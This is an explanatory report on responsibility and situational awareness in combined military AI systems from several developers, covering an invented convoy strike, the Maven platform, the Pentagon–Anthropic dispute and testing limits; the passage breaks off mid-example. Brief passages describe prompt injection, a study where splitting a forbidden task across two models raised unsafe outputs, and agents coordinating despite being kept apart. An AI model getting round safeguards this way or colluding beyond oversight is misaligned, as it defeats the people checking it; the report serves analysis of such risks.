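# Responsibility and situational awareness in the command of combined military AI systems from several developers

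## What does it mean to command AI systems built by different developers?

Commanding a combined military AI system means directing several AI systems, often from different companies and countries, that work together to find targets, plan operations or apply force. A constituent system is any one of these AI systems, each of which has its own developer and owner. The orchestration layer is the software that passes tasks and data between constituent systems and assembles their outputs. The integrator is whoever connects the pieces and makes them work together. The combined system is the whole arrangement, including the people who use it.

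Armed forces have practical reasons to bring AI into their headquarters. Sensors produce more data than a staff can review, and some militaries, including the British and Japanese, struggle to recruit and keep personnel, as Bode points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). Newer software includes AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources, rather than only answering single queries. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026).

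An officer who uses AI systems from different developers still gives orders and is responsible for them. But software may now do much of the work of carrying them out, and the officer's service did not build that software and may have no right to inspect it.

### Command and control

Command and control, which military writers usually run together and often abbreviate as C2, are different functions. Command sets the intent and the conditions under which others begin to act, while control adjusts those conditions as events unfold. In *Understanding Command and Control*, Alberts and Hayes (2006) give the example of a heated room. A person exercises command by deciding how warm the room should be, and a thermostat exercises control by comparing the temperature with that target and switching the heater on or off. A military operation involves more functions: stating the goal, assigning roles,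 setting rules of engagement and other constraints, and monitoring whether any of these need to change. Alberts and Hayes add that intent is meaningful only if it includes a position on acceptable risk, although shared training can allow that position to go unstated in normal situations.

In another version of the example, the occupants each have their own means of heating, cooling and airing the room. One person's action can then cancel another's, and the occupants have to agree among themselves who does the work of command. A coalition whose members each run their own AI on the same battlefield is in much the same position.

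Writers disagree about who, or what, can command. Alberts and Hayes allow that one person or several may perform the functions of command, or that these functions may emerge without anyone in charge. In *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*, the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann (2002) assume that only humans command. They define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and control as the structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and to manage risk.

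Pigeau and McCann use firing a rifle to illustrate the difference between command and control. Deciding when to pull the trigger is command, because the shooter has to judge whether the conditions are right and whether to accept responsibility for a hit or a miss. Watching where the rounds land and correcting the aim is control. By the same reasoning, a platoon commander who relays an order unchanged is only controlling, despite the rank. An officer using AI commands in this sense by weighing a software recommendation and accepting responsibility for it, but not by clicking it through because it is next in the queue. Someone watching the screen could not tell which the officer had done.

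Their argument rests partly on human inventiveness, and this reason looks weaker than it did in 2002. Their other reason is that only humans accept responsibility for success or failure, which does not depend on how capable software becomes.

Richard and colleagues distinguish command from control but leave open which of these functions a machine may perform. This lets them describe how AI agents change the way a headquarters works. An agent that picks which sources to query has taken over a decision, since its selection determines what information the commander has. An orchestrator that carries summaries between offices replaces exchanges between staff officers. Memory that persists from one watch to the next gives incoming operators a context they did not build. They argue that such shifts often happen without anyone in the organisation deciding on them. They infer this from how agents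 work, not from trials in a headquarters, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system informs or recommends a military decision but does not itself apply force. Bode divides its uses into describing (combining data from many sensors), predicting (finding patterns in past data and estimating what comes next) and prescribing (advising on a course of action). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

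No definition of autonomous weapons has international agreement, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The American definition, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, depends on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can watch it and override it, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The distinction therefore depends on whether the operator or the weapon chooses the target, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need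 an Overhaul* (2026) states explicitly. These definitions come from the January 2023 edition of the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that.

People in this debate also speak of a decision loop. A human in the loop authorises each use of force. A human on the loop supervises while the system detects targets and fires, and may have a few seconds to veto. When humans are off the loop, the system works without their involvement or oversight.

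This vocabulary fits a single weapon better than a chain of programs. Suppose a missile flies only to targets that an officer has selected. The missile is semi-autonomous and the officer is in the loop, even if all the officer's reasons for selecting the target came from software. Bode argues that a person placed only at the end of such a process may provide no more than the appearance of control, and she proposes speaking of agency distributed between people and machines instead. One can doubt that a machine has agency in any interesting sense and still accept that, in practice, other people and programs shape a decision well before someone gives final approval.

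### Systems of systems

Engineers use the term "system of systems" for a whole whose parts are systems in their own right. The standard account, *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998), sets two criteria. The parts must be operationally independent, meaning that each can still do useful work if the whole is taken apart. They must also be managerially independent, meaning that different organisations acquire the parts, run them at least partly for their own purposes, and continue to run them whatever happens to the whole.

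His leading example is air defence. A network of radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and command centres is a system of systems if separate offices buy the components and separate units run them, perhaps in different services. A single missile is not one. Its motor and its sensor are complicated devices, but nobody operates a missile's motor for its own sake. Maier rejects two other tests that were in common use, complexity and geographic spread. An air defence system under one strong authority is an ordinary system whether it fits on one warship or covers hundreds of square miles. (Later summaries vary: SEBoK's entry on *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, in an online handbook of systems engineering, credits the paper with five characteristics, while the text itself makes these two decisive.)

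Under the criteria, a defence ministry has a complicated system with many suppliers if it buys programs from four companies but alone decides when each one changes and how they all run. Three allied states have a system of systems if each contributes a program that it also uses at home and updates when it chooses.

The design team of a system of systems may be unable to fix a problem in one of the parts because, as Maier writes, it does not fully control how the parts develop or how their owners operate them. It can design the interfaces, which are the standards by which the parts exchange information. Maier repeats an engineers' maxim that the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers are both at the interfaces. Many of the troubled projects he has in mind went wrong because the developers believed they had more control over how the whole system evolved than they did.

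A combined system can also do things that none of its parts does alone, and it is often built for that purpose. For example, an air defence network can switch its radars on and off selectively so that an attacker has trouble targeting any one of them, which no single radar can do. Some effects of combining systems are unwelcome. Seizovic, Thorpe, Goh and colleagues (2023), who study the battle management systems through which units share a digital picture of the fight, warn that interactions among many subsystems can set off feedback loops with unpredictable results. Emergent behaviour here means behaviour of the combined system that no constituent system shows alone and that tests of the parts did not reveal.

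### The convoy

In an invented case, States A, B and C are fighting as allies and have linked their software. State A supplies an image classifier that identifies vehicle types in drone footage. State B supplies a tool that flags suspicious movement, meaning traffic that departs from an area's usual pattern. State C supplies a planner that pairs targets with available weapons. A fourth developer, a private company, supplies the orchestration layer and acts as integrator. The design resembles a coalition scenario in Richard and colleagues, where each national system sends summaries in ordinary language to a coalition-level orchestrator and each state acts through its own chain of command.

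One night, eight trucks carrying families leave a town under bombardment, driving without headlights on a farm track. The classifier correctly identifies them as army-pattern trucks, which a haulage firm bought years ago as military surplus. The movement tool correctly flags the column as unusual, because the drivers have left the main road to escape the shelling. The tool's developer accepted a fairly high rate of false alarms because an analyst in State B's own headquarters checks every such flag before anyone acts on it. The coalition's orchestration layer takes the flag without that check. It merges the two reports into one line of text describing a column of military vehicles moving covertly, and attaches a confidence of 98 per cent. State C's planner, whose engineers assumed that somebody would already have confirmed each target on the list, proposes a missile and a launch window of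 four minutes. An officer of State A reads the summary, finds nothing in it that conflicts with her orders, and approves the strike.

The 98 per cent comes from multiplying two error rates. Suppose that one in ten reports of army-pattern trucks, and one in five movement flags, are actually about civilians. If the two errors are unrelated, they occur together only one time in fifty (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). In this case both errors have the same cause, because people are fleeing in whatever trucks they could find. On such a night most of the columns that fit both descriptions may be civilian, which cannot be worked out from the two error rates alone.

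Each component system performed within its tested specification. The classifier identified the vehicle type, the movement tool found unusual traffic, and the planner matched a weapon to a target. The orchestration layer also passed its tests, which checked that it delivered complete summaries on time. No one had tested whether a flag that an analyst no longer reviewed could support a strike. Because none of the software applied force, all of it was decision support, and the case falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon.

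### What the officer knew

Situational awareness is the usual term for a commander's grasp of events. The engineer Mica Endsley, whose account is the most widely used, divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Each level builds on the one before, so a mistake at one carries into those above it.

In the convoy case, the officer's perception was roughly accurate: eight trucks of a certain type, at a certain place, with their lights off. Her comprehension failed because she took them for an enemy unit. This error led her to the wrong projection that they would soon reach the front and join the fighting.

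She also needed to understand the combined system. If she had known that the flag normally passes through an analyst, or that the 98 per cent figure was calculated by assuming unrelated errors, she would have had a reason to hesitate. People in State B knew the first fact, and the integrator's engineers presumably knew the second. Richard and colleagues treat shared awareness, meaning consistent understanding across shifts, levels of command and partners, as a separate criterion of good command and control. The coalition could have had poor shared awareness even if each officer's screen showed good information.

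### The law and the kinds of responsibility

Three duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, bear on the strike, and all three are set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Attackers are judged on what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time, so civilian deaths do not by themselves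 prove a violation. In the officer's case, most of the argument would be about precautions, and what was "feasible" for someone with four minutes and one line of text.

Asking who was responsible can mean asking about causal, moral, criminal or state responsibility. Causal responsibility is the least demanding, since it requires only a contribution to the outcome. The officer, the classifier and the haulage firm that bought the trucks all have it. Moral responsibility means that blame or praise is fitting. On most accounts, it requires some control over what happened and either knowledge of what one was doing or a culpable failure to find out. Criminal responsibility belongs to individuals, and a court must find that the accused committed a defined crime, normally with a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. A country bears state responsibility when conduct that the law attributes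 to it breaches one of its international obligations. This can lead to a duty of reparation and does not depend on the conviction of any individual.

Accountability, by contrast, is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences if the explanation is inadequate. A ship's captain may have to account for a grounding that happened while he was asleep, even if few people would blame him for it.

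Official policy tends not to distinguish these senses of responsibility. NATO's principles for AI state that "clear human responsibility shall apply", and British doctrine refers to meaningful human control, which is roughly enough human involvement for the use of force to reflect human decisions and for people to answer for it. The Cove, an Australian Army website, sets out both. In the convoy case, dozens of people and several programs share causal responsibility, but possibly none of them is morally or criminally responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Even then, State A might owe reparation, and somebody might owe the families an explanation.

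An inquiry would have to establish what the officer could have known about the column, and about the software that described it to her, during those four minutes and in the months before. It would also have to decide which of the officer, her superiors, the developers, the integrator and the three states were responsible for the deaths, and in what sense.

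## Which armed forces already combine AI from several developers and countries?

The best-documented combined system in operational use is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir operates for the Pentagon. It gathers satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence on one platform, and analysts have passed that material to language models from other companies. US forces relied on the system in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Other governments have mostly disclosed trials, purchases and plans, which provide less evidence of how such combinations work in combat.

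### Maven in the Iran war

Maven began in 2017 to help intelligence analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Its engineers trained models to pick out objects of interest. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a congressional subcommittee that good image recognition had not been enough, because analysts were still switching between eight disconnected screens. The resulting platform now has more than 50,000 users, from forward units to the president.

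The fullest public description of how outside models fit into Maven comes from a BBC report of October 2026, republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the technology told the BBC that analysts used Maven to find and organise imagery, then fed the data into Anthropic's Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. A person who had seen Palantir demonstrate the technology said officials often used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Most of these sources are anonymous, and a demonstration is weak evidence of how a headquarters works in practice. Still, the arrangement they describe resembles the convoy case, in that several programs from different developers process the material before a senior officer reads a short brief.

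Stanley credited Maven and the War Data Platform, the department's shared store of military data, with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in a matter of weeks. That averages about 173 targets a day over the 75 days between the first attacks and his statement, and the busiest days must have been well above that. He also said that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and later that synchronising targeting in the region took hours instead of weeks. The two figures may describe different steps, such as producing one option and coordinating a whole set of strikes, but he defined neither. The difference matters to whoever approves a strike, who can check a good deal in an hour but almost nothing in a few seconds.

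These are official claims. The head of the office responsible for the software made them at a hearing where he proposed extending it to three million users. He gave no error rates, no figures for civilian harm and no estimate of how many targets US forces would have struck without the software. He also did not say how many of the 13,000 targets an AI system had proposed, so the number is evidence of the scale at which people used Maven, but it is not a count of targets that AI selected.

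Stanley mentioned something else that deserves more attention than the totals. During the campaign his teams connected new sources of signals intelligence to Maven and met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Officers were therefore working with a combined system whose inputs changed while they fought. (Israel attacked Iran alongside the United States, but Stanley described no link between Maven and Israeli software.)

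### Replacing a model in service

The Pentagon also changed one of the models. Anthropic had been the first developer to place a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available) on classified government networks, and for a time the department depended on the model there.

The two sides disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to exclude the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the exclusions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. The department held that it must be able to use defence software for "all lawful purposes", without limits set by a supplier. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary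 Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and in March 2026 the department's chief information officer ordered its products removed from all departmental systems within 180 days.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares two court rulings that have since reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary and Anthropic had only enforced restrictions in its contract in good faith. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic petitioned that court for a rehearing on 13 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels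 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

The Washington judges held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design within the meaning of the statute by training it to decline certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. Their description of the technology can be accurate even if their reading of the statute is wrong. Any developer influences through training what its model will and will not do, and those tendencies remain when someone builds the model into a larger system. As in Maier's systems of systems, the people who assemble the whole do not fully control the parts.

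Claude remained in use for some time after the order to remove it. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several of them described it as embedded in Maven. On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Claude. Michael's account is hard to reconcile with that of the BBC's sources. Perhaps Palantir had switched Maven's main functions to other models while some users could still access Claude another way, but nobody has confirmed that. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown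 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play".

By September, Maven's users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead. Michael said that they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He cited no measurements, and a faster model is not necessarily more accurate. An analyst who had spent months learning where Claude tended to go wrong would have had to learn this again for a different model while operations continued. Michael expects more changes of this kind. He argues that the Pentagon should have several suppliers so that it can switch when the leading model changes, which he says happens every month, perhaps every week.

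### The agreements of May 2026

The department had by then signed up more companies. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements, announced on 1 May, cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Some reports, including Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), count seven firms because they follow the first version of the press release. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Oracle joined a few hours later.

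The eight agreements do not establish that eight models are in use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that, on the day of the announcement, some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish whether all of them were authorised to operate on the classified networks. The companies also provide different things. Michael spoke of open-source developers, developers of proprietary models and infrastructure companies. If one company's model runs on another's servers, two of the eight agreements account for only one model.

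The contracts may differ in what they permit. The department's announcement refers only to "lawful operational use". Newsmax cited a person familiar with one company's agreement, who said it requires human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. OpenAI has said it obtained assurances similar to those Anthropic wanted. The department did not publish the agreements with its announcement, so outsiders cannot compare them. If the terms vary, a planning task that passes through two companies' models could fall under two sets of restrictions, and the officer who receives the result may not know about either.

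### GenAI.mil

Several companies' models are also available on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The partnership to add ChatGPT was announced in early February 2026, according to Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal only at the end of August, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

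Official counts of the AI agents that staff have built there disagree. On 1 May the department claimed "hundreds of thousands". Two weeks later Stanley told Congress that the portal had deployed over 60,000. Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, reports more than 100,000 agents and about 25,000 sessions a day, an average of at most one session per agent every four days. Many agents are presumably idle. One official complained to DefenseScoop in September of being unable to build agents on the portal at all. The figures show enthusiasm, and perhaps loose counting, but they are poor evidence of how much work the agents do.

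AI programs form a combined system when one program's output becomes another's input. An officer who puts the same question to Gemini and Grok is using two separate tools, though Kahn thinks this is good training because users can see that the models do not all work the same way. Military staff are now building tools that draw on several platforms, sometimes in the field. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a task force, led by Captain Ryan Hetrick, whose members work alongside units and build on GenAI.mil, Maven and the War Data Platform. Hetrick says an agent his team made in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. When such a tool links several platforms, a few people in uniform do the integration, rather than a contractor with a test department.

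### Agent Network

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, is the most explicit American plan to make agents from different suppliers work together in targeting. Its stated aim is to shorten the time between receiving intelligence and giving a commander options. The agents are meant to present these options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America.

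The release names two contractors. Palantir supplies the command-and-control software that underlies Maven. Lumbra, a smaller company, supplies "AI orchestration technology", which appears to be an orchestration layer as this report uses the term. The department speaks of combining established frontier AI companies with new entrants but does not say whose language models the agents will use.

The official promise is that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Other official descriptions are less definite. The website of Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), says the project covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. MeriTalk reported that the network would keep people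 "in supervisory roles" and start with military decision-making and predictive targeting.

These statements need not contradict each other, since software can support every step of a strike without making the final choice. But supervising the software (being "on the loop") is different from deciding each case (being "in the loop"). The promise also covers only the final choice, not the options an agent has already discarded when it presents three.

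In June 2026 the Agent Network programme was entering development and fielding and had no published results. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an anonymous Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme, who described wide enthusiasm for agents in the department but admitted that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge. The article paraphrases the official as saying that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. This is one official's opinion, though an unusually frank one, and it concerns agents that a single country's defence department controls.

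### Combinations across borders

The clearest multinational example is a trial held in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. Australia, Britain and the United States, the partners in the AUKUS security pact, used drones and ground vehicles together to detect and track military targets. The British defence ministry later said that the partners had retrained AI models during flight and exchanged models with one another. Such an exchange lets one country's equipment run a model that another country trained, which combines their systems more closely than sharing a map or a list of targets. However, the trial took place on a test range and does not show that the three countries exchange models on operations.

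NATO took a simpler route by relying on one main supplier. In March 2025 its communications agency bought a version of Maven from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's military operations. Sharing one system avoids some of the difficulty of joining separately built national systems, but it makes all the national users depend on the same company. Some US allies also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, according to MyJoyOnline. The CDAO opened GIDE, its series of command-and-control experiments, to more international partners from 2023 (CDAO, 2024).

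Britain plans to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across its armed services through a Digital Targeting Web. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised it for 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion. When one service's sensor finds a target, the system is meant to send the target's details to whichever weapon suits it best, so it would connect equipment from many manufacturers.

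Aircraft makers have gone further in separating software from hardware. General Atomics announced in February 2026 that its YFQ-42A, an uncrewed aircraft developed for the US Air Force to fly alongside crewed fighters, had flown with autonomy software from Collins Aerospace. A common technical standard is meant to let the Air Force change the software without replacing the aircraft. Both companies are American, so the example involves several developers but only one country.

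Stanley described two shared environments in Ukraine that his office built with the US command in Europe. One is a registry that synchronises weapons deliveries, training and logistics. The other, Sky Blue, hosts the War Data Platform and helps the United States, NATO and the European Union organise military assistance and training. Both are multinational and in use, but they coordinate aid rather than attacks. For fighting, Ukraine has its own battle management system, Delta, which puts drone video and reports from many sources on one map and uses AI to recognise vehicles in the video. Delta combines material from many kinds of equipment during a war, but it is less clear how far AI systems from separate developers act on one another's outputs within it.

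Evidence about China is even thinner and mostly concerns what the armed forces want to buy. In 2025, Reuters reported, based on patents and procurement notices, that Chinese military bodies were seeking tools built on models from DeepSeek, a commercial developer. A tender for a product does not prove that a unit has it, or that anyone has connected it to other AI systems in a working headquarters.

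### What governments have not disclosed

For the American systems, the department has announced which companies it has agreements with, but not which models supply information to which agents, or whether a model's uncertainty is passed on with its conclusions. The convoy strike went wrong at a connection of this kind between models, and the May and June announcements do not show whether Maven or Agent Network has a similar gap.

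The announcements also leave open who would certify the combined system. The department promises that Agent Network will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but names no body that could approve or reject the combination. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) notes that each project in the January 2026 AI strategy, including Agent Network, has a single accountable leader who reports monthly, which is more than many programmes have. But the projects also have what the law firm calls aggressive timelines, and a leader who is accountable for delivering a project on schedule may not be accountable for what it does in a strike two years later.

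Michael told reporters how much of the migration from Claude was complete and which models users preferred. In the remarks that Vincent reported, he did not explain how certification works. Nor did he say whether anyone had retested Maven as a whole once the new models were in place, or what result would have stopped the change.

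## Why is the combined behaviour hard to predict?

The Pentagon could test a replacement for Claude very thoroughly and still not know how Maven would behave with the replacement inside it. Engineers usually test a complicated system in stages. They test each part alone, then join a few parts and test the behaviour this adds, and continue until they have assembled the whole system. This saves effort because later tests need not repeat earlier ones.

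Richard and colleagues point out that this saving depends on two conditions. A part must behave inside the whole roughly as it did on its own, and engineers must know how the parts affect one another, so that they can reason from the parts to the whole. They argue that AI agents weaken both conditions. They base this argument on a review of 240 documented testing practices, comparing each practice's assumptions with how agents work, and they ran no experiments. Most of the relevant experiments are civilian studies of agents that answer exam questions, write code or rewrite news articles, so the numbers may not apply to a military headquarters.

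### Interfaces written at run time

In a conventional system, engineers fix the interface between two components during design. A radar might send a fire-control computer three numbers, for bearing, range and speed, in agreed units and within agreed limits. Before anyone connects the two, a tester can feed the computer values from throughout those limits, and some that the radar should never send.

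The interface between two AI agents is whatever text the upstream agent writes. An agent describing the same drone footage twice might write "eight military trucks, purpose unclear" the first time and "military convoy moving without lights" the second. Both descriptions can be true of the same trucks, but a planning agent may respond to them differently. The planner's testers could not have tried every such description, because the upstream agent writes them only as it runs. The testers know how the planner responds to the inputs they wrote, which may not resemble the ones it receives in use.

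An agent's output also varies from run to run. Richard and colleagues imagine two staffs who give the same problem to the same planning system and get different plans, though neither has made a mistake. Each step of an agent's work feeds the next, so a small difference early on can lead to a different plan at the end. In a chain of agents, that plan becomes another agent's input.

One remedy is to make agents fill in forms instead of writing prose, but agents can then fail by replying in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025), which presents a shared code base for comparing multi-agent designs, found this problem in error logs. In one design built on a small model, 57 per cent of the failures on a set of mathematics problems came from replies in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The paper chose this case because it was an outlier, and newer models presumably follow formats better.

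Forms also don't ensure that the content is accurate. A program can reject a report that lacks coordinates, but it will accept a well-formed report that describes refugees as soldiers. Agents may also follow instructions contained in the text they retrieve, so an enemy can try to redirect an agent by planting a sentence in a document it will read, an attack called prompt injection. A fire-control computer misled by a false radar return still performs the task it was given.

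### Memory and updates

Even a complete test of the combined system would go out of date. Richard and colleagues describe a system that maintains a picture of shipping for a naval task group and hands it from one watch to the next. The system includes its own inferences from earlier observations without marking them as inferences. Its software has not changed since the test, so no rule requires another test, but its behaviour now depends on weeks of stored material that no tester saw. Wiping its memory every morning would return it to its tested state, but officers want the system because it carries information from one watch to the next.

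Declared updates are easier to notice, but they can combine in many ways. Suppose a combined system is made up of six systems, and the allies use four versions of each. There are then 4⁶, or 4,096, possible configurations. At an hour per test, trying each one once would take about 171 days of continuous work. Because agents vary between runs, a careful tester might want thirty runs of each configuration, which would take fourteen years for a single scenario. When one developer releases a fifth version of its system, that adds 1,024 untested configurations.

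In practice, testers run only a sample of the possible configurations. Many software faults come from an interaction between two components, so testers often make sure that every pair of versions from different systems appears together in at least one test. Six systems with four versions each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of versions, for a total of 240. One test of a full configuration covers 15 of these, so at least 16 tests are needed, and a good design needs only a few more.

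That is far fewer than 4,096, but it is enough only if each fault involves just a few components. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this assumption for groups of agents. The convoy strike depended on all four programs at once, so testing any two of them together might have found nothing wrong.

### Behaviour that belongs to no single part

Richard and colleagues identify four ways a group of agents can behave differently from what tests of the individual agents suggest. The group can behave in ways that nobody can trace to any one agent. Outputs that are each valid can contradict one another. Errors can seem more authoritative as agents relay them. The connections between agents can affect the result as much as the agents themselves do.

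A feedback loop is a simple example of behaviour that appears only when programs are combined. Suppose the movement tool from the convoy example wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary vehicles, a rate that its developer has stated and its users accept. Another program sends more drones to wherever flags are frequent. In one sector the cameras film 100 vehicles a day and produce about two false flags. One day there happen to be four, and the second program triples the coverage. The cameras now film 300 vehicles a day and produce about six false flags. A planner that counts flags now has apparent evidence of an enemy build-up, although nothing in the sector has changed. The false alarm rate is still 2 per cent, and the second program has followed its rules. The loop is easy to explain once someone has drawn it, but testing either program alone would not reveal it.

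*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists feedback loops of this kind among the ways groups of AI systems go wrong. It also warns that harmless systems may acquire new capabilities or goals when combined. The point about capabilities has some experimental support from a test by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited by Richard and colleagues. An attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time from two models used together, but less than 3 per cent of the time from either model alone. An attacker might do this by splitting a forbidden task into pieces that look innocent. The result is evidence that models with good individual safety records can be unsafe together. Because the attacker was trying to cause harm, it is little guide to how often a headquarters would run into trouble by accident.

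Coordination can also arise without an attacker. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks in July 2026 coordinated in an unplanned way, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

### Valid outputs that contradict one another

Richard and colleagues illustrate joint inconsistency with a planning system that assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three agents. Suppose the supply agent assumes that a battalion stays west of a river until noon, when its fuel arrives. The strike agent plans for the battalion to cross at nine, and the reconnaissance agent schedules its drones for the afternoon. A specialist could approve any of the three plans, and the battalion would still cross without fuel or drones. Staff officers used to find such clashes by talking to each other, and an orchestration layer that merges the plans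 may remove those conversations without replacing them.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment resembling the coalition case. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose what its car should do. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5 per cent) before this training and in 31 of 40 (77.5 per cent) after it.

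Both rules are good, but each model had learned a different one, so the training that suited each model to its own country made the pair perform worse. Armies train people, and increasingly software, on national doctrine, so something similar could happen when allies connect their systems. However, the experiment was small and used a model that is now old, and its designers chose a conflict they knew about. An integrator who knew that the two conventions differed could have told both models which side to use. The problem is harder when nobody realises that a convention exists, as with State B's practice of having an analyst check every flag.

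### Errors that gain authority

An error in one report can become more persuasive after passing through three programs. A later summary may drop the original's caveat for brevity. Because several systems have handled the conclusion, the final reader may assume that they have checked it.

Hammond and colleagues tested how well facts survive repeated rewriting. They took 100 news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article eight times in a row, in varying styles, and answered the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6 per cent of the remaining accuracy, which someone checking a single rewrite could easily accept. Some of the loss came from following the instructions, which asked for things like a humorous tone or a teenage audience. A current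 model told to keep the facts when summarising an intelligence report would probably lose fewer of them, but it could not be relied on to keep them all.

Bias can build up along a chain of agents in the same way. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to track bias along several arrangements of agents. The last agent in the line was much more biased than the first for every language model tested.

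*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case closer to the convoy. Agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case from the study, agents criticised each other's answers, and the criticism suppressed a correct minority view. Adding a round of discussion therefore does not necessarily fix a chain that passes on errors. The study analysed both cases in detail, but as single cases they are poor evidence of how often such failures occur.

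### When two systems agree

Two AI systems from different companies are independent sources only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. This matters because officers are trained to look for a second source, and a second system appears to provide one.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are hostile, and two classifiers each detect 90 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other 900. One classifier alone flags 90 hostile vehicles and 90 others, so a vehicle it flags has only a 50 per cent chance of being hostile.

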